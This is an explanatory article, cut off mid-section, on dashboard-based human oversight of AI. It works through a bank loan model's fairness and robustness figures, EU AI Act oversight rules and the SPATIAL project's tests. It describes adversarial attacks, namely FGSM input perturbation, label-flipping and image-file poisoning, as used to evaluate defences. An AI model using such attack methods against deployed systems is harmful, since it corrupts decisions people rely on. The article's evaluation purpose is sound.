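# Overseeing AI decisions with dashboards and repeated adjustment of fairness, robustness and resilience

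## What oversight through a dashboard is

Oversight through a dashboard is a way for people to supervise an artificial intelligence (AI) system using measurements. Software measures qualities of the system's model, the component that has learned from data how to turn inputs into predictions, and displays the results on a screen. People then decide whether to rely on the model for the task at hand and whether to ask for changes to it. Huber Flores (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Tartu in Estonia, proposed this form of oversight in *AI Sensors and Dashboards*, an article in the engineering magazine *Computer*. His work was part of SPATIAL, a European research project on trustworthy AI.

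Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans to predict whether an applicant will repay. The model recommends approval when the predicted chance of repayment is high enough. A loan officer sees each recommendation and makes the final decision.

At this bank, supervision would be a loop that begins with sensors. A sensor is software that measures one property of a model, its data or its training process and reports the result. One sensor might compare approval rates between groups of applicants, while another might add small errors to the application forms and count how many recommendations change. The dashboard shows these measurements on one screen. An overseer reads the screen and decides how far to rely on the model. The overseer is a person with the task and the authority to watch the system and to disregard, correct or stop it. Reliance means acting on the model's output, and it is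 appropriate when the overseer follows good outputs and rejects bad ones.

If the figures look wrong, the loan officer, or an applicant who has seen them, can send feedback to the people who have the skill and permission to change the model. Those people re-tune it by moving the approval threshold, altering the training data or training the model again, to change the balance between properties such as fairness and robustness. The sensors then measure the changed model. *SPATIAL* (Ottun, Marasinghe and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that works this way. Each change produces a new version of the model or its data, and a comparison tool shows the versions side by side.

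### Fairness, robustness and resilience

Flores lists thirteen qualities that affect whether a model deserves trust, including privacy, security and explainability. The model's use determines which ones belong at the top of the screen. He expects fairness to matter a great deal in lending, hiring and health care, but less in a delivery drone. Three of the thirteen recur in his account of what a dashboard would show.

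Fairness is how evenly a model's decisions or errors fall on different groups or on similar individuals, under a stated definition. General descriptions leave that definition open. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes fairness as the absence of bias that would lead to unequal treatment and harm certain people. A bank could pursue this by approving every group at the same rate, or by rejecting creditworthy applicants at the same low rate in every group, and a model can meet one of these standards while failing the other. Someone therefore has to choose a definition before a sensor can measure fairness.

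Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when inputs are noisy, shifted or deliberately altered. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a broader definition from an international technical specification, under which a robust system performs steadily across many circumstances, including uses its makers did not foresee.

Resilience is how well a system withstands an attack or failure and recovers from it. Robustness also covers withstanding an attack, but not recovery. Suppose a dishonest broker feeds invented repayment records into the bank's training data, hoping that the next version of the model will favour his clients. If the model is robust to this kind of tampering, the false records barely change its predictions and the attack fails. If the predictions do change, the bank's resilience shows in whether somebody notices the jump in approvals, how fast the bank can go back to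 the earlier version, whether it can find and remove the false records, and how many bad loans it makes in the meantime. Much of the recovery depends on backups, procedures and staff outside the model.

*Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) describes the same process as absorbing a loss of performance, recovering and then adapting. Adaptation distinguishes resilience from older fault-tolerance methods, such as keeping spare copies of a component, which usually deal with failures that engineers already know about. A resilient system is also better defended after a disruption than it was before.

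A high score for robustness is poor evidence of resilience, and the reverse is also true. The *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested software agents that learn by trial and error to work together. Some recovered well from a disturbed starting position but failed under constant noise, while others coped with constant noise but could not recover from an unusual starting position, often because they had seldom met one in training. A dashboard therefore needs separate sensors for robustness and resilience, each labelled with what it measures. Researchers use the two words loosely. In *The SPATIAL Architecture*, Ottun, Marasinghe and colleagues (2024) define resilience as the ability to resist and recover, yet they use both "resilience" and "robustness" to describe how one of their models kept its accuracy after they corrupted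 its training data.

### Three claims about dashboards

Flores predicts that every application with AI in it will come with sensors and a dashboard. He argues that developers can verify ordinary software with formal methods, but those methods do not carry over to models that learn their behaviour from training data, so he proposes measurement instead. Three claims come from his article and the SPATIAL project, and they need different kinds of evidence.

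Flores claims that dashboards can help people decide whether to use AI for a particular task. He imagines a passenger who checks a self-driving car's safety and performance figures on a phone before getting in. His article contains no experiment testing this claim, and he acknowledges that people may come to take the AI's behaviour for granted and seldom open the dashboard. He thinks it would still be useful to auditors who examine an application before release and to staff who have to react quickly to a cyberattack. In *The SPATIAL Architecture*, Ottun and colleagues tested whether their measurements registered attacks on models and how quickly the system responded under load. They left the study of how users react to the dashboard for future work.

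The second claim is that the properties trade off against one another, so people must re-tune a model as stakeholders' requirements differ. A stakeholder is anyone with a legitimate interest in how the model behaves, such as an applicant, a loan officer, a developer or a regulator. Flores describes the trade-offs, including those between accuracy and fairness and between robustness and privacy. Ottun and colleagues add that if different stakeholders want different balances, somebody has to keep adjusting the model over time. These points need separate treatment because an engineer can measure whether fairness reduces accuracy in a given model, but that measurement cannot settle how much accuracy the bank should give up.

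Ottun and colleagues also make the third claim, that tuning is a repeated process that takes in human feedback. They write that a key challenge is to build this process into the construction of models. Flores had already raised part of the difficulty in his article when he asked which changes an individual should be able to demand. Deleting one's own data from the training set is a smaller request than replacing the learning algorithm, but even that alters a model other people depend on. He also warns that people who tune a model can introduce their own biases or open a back door, a hidden weakness that an attacker can use later.

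He proposes separating who can inspect a model from who can change it. In his example of a bank loan model, ordinary users can inspect the model's fairness on the dashboard, but only designated experts can apply their feedback. He doubts that end users will ever tune such models directly and expects defined authorities to hold that power.

However, Flores also wants sensors to negotiate with one another and automatically settle on a balance of properties that suits the application. A person who watches that process supervises a compromise that software has already made, which is a much smaller role than choosing the compromise. Ottun and colleagues treat automatic negotiation as a later step that would require more autonomous sensors. In their prototype, as *The SPATIAL Architecture* describes it, the dashboard mainly displayed results, and active tuning by stakeholders was still to come.

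Ottun (2025) continued work on the idea in *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Flores. *AI Application Operations* (2026), a framework for organisations that run AI, includes dashboards that combine signals of reliability, explanation and confidence so operators can interpret and override the system's outputs.

### Who does the overseeing

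"The overseer" is a simplification, since the bank would need several people with different jobs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for dividing the work, which grew out of an interdisciplinary seminar in 2025. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. By that standard, installing an accurate dashboard does not by itself make a bank's oversight effective. In the framework, the dashboard is an optional supporting technology.

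Every overseer in the framework repeats the same cycle of monitoring the system, assessing the risk against the goals of oversight, deciding, intervening, and monitoring again to see what the intervention did. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers at which people do this.

In the real-time layer, a person handles individual cases as they arise. The framework's example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. At the bank, this person is the loan officer. If the dashboard shows that the model makes many errors about self-employed applicants, the officer can examine those applications by hand or set the model's recommendation aside. But a figure on the dashboard is an average over many applicants, so the officer needs an applicant's file to tell whether the recommendation about that applicant is wrong.

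Technicians work in the systemic layer, where they watch aggregates over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. Gaube and colleagues place monitoring group fairness in this kind of longer-term work, since unequal treatment of groups appears across many decisions and may not be visible in any one of them. Dashboard figures suit this job best. A technician at the bank could use them to catch drift, the decline in a model's performance as real-world conditions diverge from its training data, and to check whether the latest re-tuning fixed one property but worsened another.

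The compliance layer belongs to people who enforce legal and contractual duties. In the hospital example, a compliance officer draws on patient reports and orders that a model be retrained. At the bank, a compliance officer could compare the fairness figures with the bank's own limits, record the figures for the regulator, and require the technicians to act when a figure crosses a limit.

These are roles, and one person can hold several. The radiologist who uses the diagnostic tool also oversees it, and can report a pattern of errors to the layer above. A single intervention may also involve several people. In the hospital, clinical safety officers read the trends on a performance dashboard, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it.

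Kowald and colleagues use an older vocabulary that sorts people by how closely they are involved. The loan officer who reviews every recommendation is "in the loop". The technician who monitors the system and steps in or redesigns it is "on the loop". Whoever decided that the bank should use a model for loans is "in command". Flores's claim about deciding whether to use AI for a task fits that person better than it fits the loan officer, who usually decides whether to accept one recommendation.

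Dividing the work creates its own weakness. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring can fail because the relevant information is missing, unnoticed or misread, and intervention can fail because the overseer lacks authority, skill or time. When they applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that each of two designated overseers would leave the responsibility to the other. They warn most strongly against structures that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates only an illusion of control. Flores's separation of monitoring a model from changing it comes close to such a structure. A loan officer who sees a bad fairness figure but can neither alter the model nor reliably reach someone who can is in that position, unless the officer is free to stop using the model.

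### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI from 2024, requires that freedom for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's page *AI Act* gives credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use, so the bank's model would fall within the rules.

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, including through suitable interface tools. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. Some of them the provider builds in, where that is technically feasible, and others it identifies for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. As far as is appropriate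 and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
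- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

A dashboard could serve the first and third of these directly, but Article 14 does not require one or list figures that an overseer must see. The fourth item on its list covers both decisions the dashboard is supposed to inform: whether to use the system and whether to accept a given output. The list does not entitle an overseer to have the model re-tuned. The loan officer must be able to reject a recommendation that looks unfair, but the power to demand a fairer model would have to come from elsewhere, such as the bank's own rules.

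None of this binds the bank yet. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes, but the European Parliament and the Council postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. According to the regulation's preamble, the burden on companies comes from late technical standards and from delays in setting up the national bodies and procedures for checking compliance. For most systems already in service on the relevant date, the obligations will begin only if their design later changes significantly.

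## How the figures on the dashboard are produced

Every figure on a dashboard comes from a formula and a set of test cases. An overseer who reads "fairness: 0.67" needs to know which formula produced the number, whether a higher value is better, and how many people the calculation covered. The bank's loan model is small enough to work through by hand.

### The loan model in numbers

Suppose the bank tests the model on 1,000 applicants from two groups, A and B, which might be two age bands. Each recommendation to approve counts as an approval.

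| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Would not repay | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Approved | 360 | 160 | 520 |
| Approved and would repay | 320 | 130 | 450 |
| Approved but would not repay | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Rejected but would repay | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Rejected and would not repay | 160 | 170 | 330 |

Accuracy is the share of recommendations that are correct. The model correctly approves 450 people and correctly rejects 330, so its accuracy is 780 out of 1,000, or 78%. Approving everyone would be correct for the 600 people who would repay, giving 60% accuracy without a model. An accuracy figure means little without a baseline like this, especially when one outcome is much more common than the other.

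A real bank could not fill in the whole table, because it learns whether people repay only after lending to them. It does not know how many rejected applicants would have repaid. It can test the model on past borrowers, but an earlier model or a loan officer had already judged them safe, and they may differ from today's applicants. These problems affect every fairness figure that uses repayment.

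### Fairness figures

| Figure | Formula | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | lowest group's approval rate ÷ highest group's | 40% ÷ 60% = 0.67 |
| True-positive rate, or recall | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | A 80%, B 65% |
| True-positive gap | difference between the groups' true-positive rates | 15 points |
| False-positive rate | approved non-repayers ÷ all non-repayers | A 20%, B 15% |
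| Average odds gap | (true-positive gap + false-positive gap) ÷ 2 | (15 + 5) ÷ 2 = 10 points |
| Precision | approved repayers ÷ everyone approved | A 89%, B 81% |

The selection-rate ratio uses only approvals, so the bank can calculate it on the day it makes the decisions. A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. A lower ratio may reflect a difference in base rates, the shares of people in each group who would repay, rather than more mistakes about one group. Here the base rate is two-thirds in group A and half in group B, so even a model that made no mistakes would have a ratio of 0.75.

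The true-positive gap covers only applicants who would repay a loan. The model rejects 20% of these applicants in group A and 35% in group B. If it approved group B's good payers at group A's rate, 30 more of them would get a loan. The bank has to wait months or years to calculate the gap, since it depends on who repays.

The average odds gap also takes into account people who would not repay. The model approves more of them in group A as well, so applicants from that group are more likely to get a loan whether or not they would repay it. If one group had a true-positive rate 10 points higher and the other had a false-positive rate 10 points higher, a sensor that keeps the plus and minus signs would average the gaps to zero and display a perfect score. Ignoring the signs when averaging avoids this problem.

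Precision differs between the groups too, and closing one of these gaps can widen another.

Consistency compares similar individuals, so it needs no groups. For each applicant, a sensor finds the most similar applicants, often five, and calculates the share of them who were approved. It subtracts that share from the applicant's own result, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. If an applicant was approved and so were four of the five most similar applicants, the difference is 0.2. Consistency is 1 minus the average size of these differences. Somebody has to decide what makes two applicants similar. If postcode counts, the sensor may never compare people from a poor district with people from a rich one.

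### How far chance can move a figure

Another 1,000 applicants would give somewhat different figures even if the model stayed the same. For the true-positive gap, statisticians estimate this variation from the two rates and the number of repayers behind each:

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 400 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.039

Multiplying this standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 points at 95% confidence, so the range around the 15-point gap is roughly 7 to 23 points. If the bank repeated the test many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true gap. The bank can be fairly sure that the model favours group A's good payers, but it cannot tell from this sample whether the difference is small or severe.

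With a tenth of the data, the margin grows to about 24 points and the range runs from −9 to 39, so the same 15-point gap could come from a model that treats the groups equally. A technician watching a weekly chart based on 100 applicants would see large jumps in measured fairness even when the model hasn't changed.

Most of the uncertainty comes from group B, which has only 200 repayers. Doubling their number would cut the margin from 7.7 to 6.1 points, while doubling the repayers in group A would cut it only to 7.2. A fairness sensor is usually meant to protect minorities, the people about whom it has the least data. To cut the margin to 2 points, the bank would need about 15,000 applicants in the same proportions.

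The other figures also vary. The selection-rate ratio of 0.67 has a range of about 0.58 to 0.76. The 5-point gap in false-positive rates has a margin of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance. The average odds gap combines this gap with a true-positive gap that is probably real. Technicians comparing two versions of a model can reduce the noise by testing both on the same applicants.

An overseer can take a figure's uncertainty into account only if the screen shows a margin of error next to it. Few visualisation tools seem to have made uncertainty a priority. In *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Chatzimparmpas (2025) sorted 542 techniques for increasing trust in AI and found that 84 addressed awareness of uncertainty and 29 the fairness of the learning method.

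### Data on group membership

A sensor can compare groups only if the bank has recorded which group each applicant belongs to. The bank needs this record even if it leaves ethnicity out of the model's inputs, because the model can still reproduce a difference between ethnic groups through inputs that vary with ethnicity, such as postcode or type of work. The bank can give the group data to the sensor without giving it to the model.

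The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives some of this information special protection. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the special categories include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not among them. The bank could therefore measure fairness by age under the ordinary data-protection rules, but it needs a specific legal ground to measure it by ethnic origin.

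The AI Act gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems from the start. The 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk obligations also added Article 4a, which gives the same permission to organisations that use a high-risk system, and to those that supply or use any other AI system or model. If the bank bought its loan model from another company, it would be one of the deployers that gained the permission. According to Mondaq (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

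The permission is an exception, and it covers only processing that is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The text adopted by the European Parliament and Council sets these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonyms in place of names.
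- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Some of these conditions are hard to meet with a dashboard. A sensor that sends applicants' ethnicity to an outside company for analysis would conflict with the ban on sharing, so the bank would have to do the calculation itself. Deletion is a harder problem for repeated measurement, because the bank must delete the data once it has corrected a bias, and then cannot use that data to check whether the next version of the model reintroduces the bias.

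Article 4a does not require deployers to look for bias. A bank that buys a model and never records ethnicity can leave figures by ethnicity off its dashboard without breaching the article. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data for bias, and the amendment's preamble says they should be able to use the legal ground while they prepare to meet that duty.

Before the amendment passed, the EU's two data-protection bodies asked lawmakers to allow such processing only when strictly necessary, with clear limits and good safeguards, the National Law Review reported. The final text keeps the strict necessity test and applies the same conditions to everyone who uses the permission.

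### Robustness and resilience figures

Robust accuracy is the share of cases in which a model gives the correct answer and would still give it after any change of a stated kind, up to a stated size. Suppose the bank wants to allow for applicants who misstate their income by up to 5%. If an error within that limit could reverse 60 of the model's 780 correct recommendations, its robust accuracy is 720 out of 1,000, or 72%. With a limit of 1%, the figure would be the same or higher, so the overseer cannot interpret it unless the dashboard also shows the limit.

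Engineers can rarely check every possible change, so they usually attack the model and count the correct answers that survive. This gives an upper limit, since a stronger attack might find harmful changes that the first one missed. A common and quick attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

altered input = original input + ε × sign(gradient of the model's error)

For each part of the input, the gradient gives the direction of change that would increase the model's error. FGSM moves every part by the same small step, ε, in that direction. On a loan form, it might lower one number slightly and raise another to push the model towards the wrong answer.

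For resilience, SPATIAL uses two figures, which Ottun and colleagues call impact and complexity. Impact is the damage an attack does, and complexity is the effort it costs the attacker. A resilient model should have low impact and high complexity. The calculation depends on the type of attack:

| Attack | Impact | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering inputs to a finished model | number of altered inputs that the model gets wrong | computing effort needed to create the altered inputs |
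| Poisoning: altering the training data | change in a performance measure, such as accuracy | share of the training data that the attacker altered |

If the dishonest broker's invented records make up 5% of the training data and the retrained model's accuracy falls from 78% to 74%, complexity is 5% and impact is 4 percentage points. But the broker only wants loans for his own clients. If he has few clients, he could succeed while accuracy barely changed and impact stayed close to zero.

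Neither figure measures recovery, which the bank would have to time separately.

### How SPATIAL calculates and delivers them

SPATIAL separates the sensor, which sits in the application, from the calculation, which runs in programs called microservices. The sensor is an application programming interface (API), a connection through which one program requests work from another. It sends the model or data and receives a result. Each microservice handles one metric or property. A gateway checks that the request is authorised, passes it to the right microservice and returns the result for display.

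At the bank, a request for the true-positive gap would include the recommendations, repayment outcomes and group labels, and the fairness service would return 0.15. The shorter *SPATIAL* paper lists other services for privacy, for explaining predictions, and for detecting stolen models and poisoned data. A language model rewords the results to suit the type of user logged in.

This design lets engineers replace one formula without rewriting the application. Ottun and colleagues chose it because technical metrics and legal requirements do not yet match. They took their metrics from common technical practice and left out the legal analysis, so a figure from SPATIAL is not evidence that a model complies with the law.

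They also conclude that every step in building a model needs sensors, from collecting and labelling the data to training and deployment, because an attacker can interfere at any step. Measuring at several steps also helps locate a problem. On the loan data, a sensor comparing the groups' repayment rates would give a ratio of 0.75, and one comparing the model's approvals would give 0.67. A technician who saw both could tell that the groups already differed in the data and that the model had widened the difference.

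### Fairness figures from a fall detector

Ottun and colleagues demonstrated the fairness service on data for a phone application that detects when an elderly person falls and calls for medical help. The data consists of 11,771 movement recordings from 30 people, covering nine everyday activities and eight kinds of fall. The dashboard compared people by age and by gender.

| Figure | Age | Gender |
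|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Disparate impact | −0.368 | 0.022 |
| Disparity in predictions | −0.375 | 0.030 |
| Equal opportunity | −0.075 | 0.017 |
| Fairness score | 0.375 | 0.030 |

"Disparate impact" often means the selection-rate ratio, but a ratio of two rates cannot be negative. SPATIAL's negative figure must therefore be a difference. On the loan model, the ratio is 0.67 and the difference is −0.20. An overseer who expected one and saw the other could badly misjudge the model.

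The fairness score is more confusing. The scores are the same size as the disparities in predictions, so age, which has the larger disparity, gets the higher score. Ottun and colleagues nevertheless read the positive scores as a sign of fair practice. A reader who assumed that higher scores are better would conclude that the model is fairer by age than by gender, although the other figures indicate the opposite.

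For a fall detector, a difference in prediction rates may not be unfair. If one age group's recordings contain more falls, a correct model will detect more falls in that group. The equal-opportunity figure is more useful if the service counts a fall as the positive outcome, because it would then mean that the model misses real falls 7.5 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. But the data come from only 30 people. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so thousands of them cannot make up for having so few people of each age.

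### Testing the figures with attacks

Ottun and colleagues tested SPATIAL's measurements with two sets of attacks. The first set used the fall data, on which they trained five models to distinguish falls from other activities. They assumed an attacker who has access to the training data but knows nothing about the model. This attacker flips labels at random, so that some falls are labelled as other activities and some other activities as falls. They flipped between 1% and 50% of the labels, retrained the models and tested them on clean data.

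Before the attack, the simplest model, logistic regression, was 73% accurate and a decision tree 90%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and two neural networks each reached 97%. As the share of flipped labels rose, mean accuracy across the five models fell from about 90% to 75%. The random forest held up best. It was 93% accurate when 30% of the labels were wrong, but at 40% its performance dropped so far that Ottun and colleagues called it unusable.

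Here the robustness sensor gives an overseer a reason to prefer the random forest to the neural networks, which accuracy on clean data alone would not have given. The mean of 75% is harder to interpret. When an attacker flips half the labels at random in a two-class task, the labels no longer contain any information about which recordings are falls, so a mean that high would be surprising if it describes the models at 50% poisoning.

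The experiment also depended on a clean test set. If false records enter the bank's database before its engineers split the data into training and test sets, both sets will contain them, and the accuracy figure may not show the damage. The bank would need to keep a protected set of checked records for testing.

Ottun and colleagues also looked for signs of poisoning in explanations of the model's predictions. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. For each fall in the test data, they found the five most similar cases and measured how much the explanations differed. The differences grew with the amount of poisoning, so a sudden rise could serve as a warning, but engineers would first have to choose a threshold and find out how often a clean model crosses it.

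The second set of attacks used a model that recognises what someone is doing online from patterns in network traffic. The data had 382 traces: 304 of web browsing, 34 of web interactions and 44 of video streaming. Ottun and colleagues assumed an attacker inside the organisation who knows the model completely. They used FGSM to alter all 103 test traces, then tested the altered traces on a neural network and on two models built from decision trees, LightGBM and XGBoost.

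| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 96% | 71% | 29% |
| LightGBM | 94% | 72% | 28% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 54% | 45% |

Browsing makes up about 80% of the traces. If the test set had a similar mix, labelling every trace "browsing" would have been about 80% accurate. All three models were less accurate than that after the attack, and only 14 to 16 percentage points more accurate before it.

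With 103 test cases, the accuracy figures after the attack have margins of error of 9 or 10 points, so the one-point difference between the neural network and LightGBM is meaningless. But XGBoost's larger drop in accuracy is probably real. Ottun and colleagues created the altered traces using only the neural network, so an attack designed for LightGBM or XGBoost could lower those models' accuracy further.

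The impact figures add little to the accuracy figures. Each is within a percentage point of the model's error rate on the altered traces (100% minus its accuracy after the attack), so it includes mistakes the model would have made without the attack. For example, the neural network's accuracy fell by 25 points, but its impact is 29%.

Complexity was 37.86 microseconds for all three models because the same set of altered traces was used for each, so the figure can't be used to compare how hard the models were to attack. It also excludes the effort of obtaining inside knowledge of the model, which may be the hardest part for a real attacker. In the poisoning tests on the same data, Ottun and colleagues found that complexity increased with the amount of poisoning, but this follows from their definition of complexity there as the share of data poisoned.

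The evasion attack changed how much importance SHAP assigned to different inputs. For recognising browsing, the importance of one network protocol fell by about 16%, while that of another almost doubled. Ottun and colleagues concluded that such a shift can show that something has changed, but not what caused it or how much performance fell overall.

These attack experiments did not measure fairness, so they cannot show whether the flipped labels harmed one age group more than another, or whether the random forest's robustness made it less fair.

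### What the dissertation added

Ottun repeats these experiments in his dissertation and adds more tests of poisoned data. In one, he trained a neural network to sort 2,527 photographs of litter by material, as a drone might when looking for rubbish. The network was 70% accurate on clean data. He then poisoned some of the data by hiding extra information in the image files. Accuracy dropped to 52% with 10% or 20% poisoned, but was 62% at 30% and 67% at 40%.

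Ottun suggests that the poisoned patterns begin to dominate as their share grows. The result means that accuracy on a dashboard is an unreliable warning of poisoning. With about 250 test images, 67% is within the margin of error of the original 70%, so an overseer could have missed the heaviest poisoning.

He also developed AntiVenom, which is meant to detect poisoning in systems where many devices share the work of training. Poisoned data can change how hard a device has to work, so AntiVenom monitors signs such as processor temperature and speed, rather than the model or its data, and flags suspicious devices for a person to review. It classified cases as poisoned or clean with 69% to 80% accuracy.

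A detector that is right 80% of the time would still produce many false alarms if few devices have poisoned data. Suppose 5 of 100 devices do, and the detector is equally accurate on poisoned and clean devices. It would flag 4 of the poisoned devices and 19 of the clean ones, so most of the reviewer's 23 alarms would be false.

### Speed and cost

A sensor's result has to arrive in time for somebody to use it. In Ottun and colleagues' load tests, the service for evasion impact took about 1.6 seconds on average with nearly 100 requests at once. SHAP explanations took about 0.23 seconds for simple data. Explanations of images took more than a second when several people requested them at once, and the delay grew with each additional user.

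Ottun tested more of the services, with up to 100 simulated users. Fairness figures took about 1.6 seconds, but charts of similar information took about 16.9 seconds because the system had to draw them. A simulated poisoning attack took about 18 seconds because the service has to alter the data and retrain the model. The privacy service timed out under heavy use until its developers made it store and reuse the result of one slow calculation.

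The system also needs a lot of hardware. The first load tests used six machines, including one with a graphics processor and 128 gigabytes of memory for the resilience service alone. Ottun and colleagues concluded that SPATIAL can provide relevant insights, but that the analysis takes too much time and too many resources for critical applications.

These delays would hardly matter to the bank, which could calculate fairness overnight and run simulated attacks before releasing each new version of the model. The delays matter much more for a passenger about to enter a self-driving car or for staff responding to a cyberattack, two of the uses Flores had in mind.

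The tests timed simulated users, who sent requests but did not have to understand the answers. No one in these experiments used the figures to decide whether to rely on a model or change it. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary of the project's final phase, describes four industrial pilots, which the partners used to validate the technology. Ottun's dissertation includes a study with human participants, but they contributed training data and did not read a dashboard.

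## Whether the figures help a person decide when to rely on a model

The bank's managers decide whether to adopt the loan model, and the loan officer decides whether to follow each recommendation. Most dashboard figures are averages, so they suit the managers' decision much better than the officer's.

Researchers have mostly studied the kind of decision the officer makes. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers in which a person receives a prediction and chooses whether to follow it. Such experiments can show whether figures improve individual decisions, but they provide little evidence on whether a good dashboard would lead managers to adopt better models.

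### Adopting a model and following a recommendation

Suppose the loan officer, working alone, would judge 70% of group A's applicants correctly and 77% of group B's. The officer would then make 728 correct decisions on the bank's 1,000 test applicants, compared with 780 for the model. If future applicants resemble the test applicants, the bank would make about 52 fewer mistakes per thousand by following the model every time. The managers don't need to know which applicants those are. They must also consider fairness and the cost of a bad loan, but these too are questions about applicants as a whole.

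An accuracy of 78% means that about 22 in every 100 recommendations are wrong, but it doesn't show the officer whether the recommendation for a particular applicant is one of them. If the officer overrode ten recommendations at random, about eight correct decisions would become mistakes and about two mistakes would become correct decisions. Overriding raises accuracy only when more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

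To rely on a model appropriately, a person has to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Following bad recommendations is over-reliance, and rejecting good ones is under-reliance. A display that only makes people more willing to follow the model reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to intervene. Psychologists who study such tasks distinguish how readily a person raises an alarm from how well the alarms match real problems. An overall accuracy figure can affect how readily a person overrides the model, but it doesn't help them tell which recommendations to override.

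Choosing better when to rely on the model could improve accuracy a lot. If the officer's mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the two would disagree about roughly 374 of the 1,000 applicants. The model would be right about 213 of them and the officer about 161. Someone who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would reach 94% accuracy. The real maximum is probably lower, because the officer and the model read the same application form and would share some mistakes.

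### Following the model for one group only

Accuracy figures for each group are more useful to the officer than a single average. The model is more accurate than the officer for group A but slightly less accurate for group B, so the bank could follow the model for group A and let the officer decide for group B.

| Policy | Group A correct | Group B correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides alone | 420 of 600 (70%) | 308 of 400 (77%) | 72.8% |
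| Always follow the model | 480 of 600 (80%) | 300 of 400 (75%) | 78.0% |
| Follow the model for A only | 480 of 600 (80%) | 308 of 400 (77%) | 78.8% |

The gain over always following the model is eight correct decisions per thousand, and the officer has to work through 400 applications to get it. With only 400 test applicants in group B, the two-point advantage could also be due to chance.

The policy uses different procedures for different groups, which may be unfair even if the policy makes fewer mistakes. Applicants in group B would get an officer who can ask questions and consider circumstances the form leaves out. They might also wait longer, and only they would be exposed to the officer's prejudices.

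The same accuracy can also result from different mistakes, which affect different people. The officer could reach 77% in group B by rejecting all 200 people who would not repay and approving only 108 of the 200 who would. The true-positive gap between the groups would then grow from 15 points to 26. The officer could also reach 77% by approving all 200 who would repay and 92 who would not, which would put group B's true-positive rate 20 points above group A's. Because the model's own fairness figures no longer describe what happens to group B, the bank would have to measure the fairness of the whole procedure, including the officer's decisions.

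If the groups differ in ethnic origin, the bank would be choosing each applicant's procedure by ethnicity. The EU permits processing such data to find and correct bias, but raising accuracy is a different purpose. The bank could instead divide applicants by something that explains the model's mistakes, such as a short credit history, although that may be more common in one group.

When an organisation reviews only a sample of automated decisions, people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices, especially if the system works badly for their group. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, raises this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and recommends representative samples, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. For the bank, that would mean the officer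 still looks at some applicants from group A.

### Experiments with accuracy and confidence figures

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reviews earlier experiments in which people trusted a model more and followed it more often when they were shown that its accuracy was high. In one of these, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to detect deception with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time, compared with 51% for people alone. Showing people the AI's predictions, accuracy or explanations improved their decisions because they relied more often on a system much more accurate than they were, but they accepted more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones.

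Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when the person and the model are about equally good. They asked 72 online workers to predict from eight facts whether somebody in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. For each case, some participants also saw a confidence score, which told them how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. This kind of score is closer to what a loan officer needs than an overall average, because it varies by applicant.

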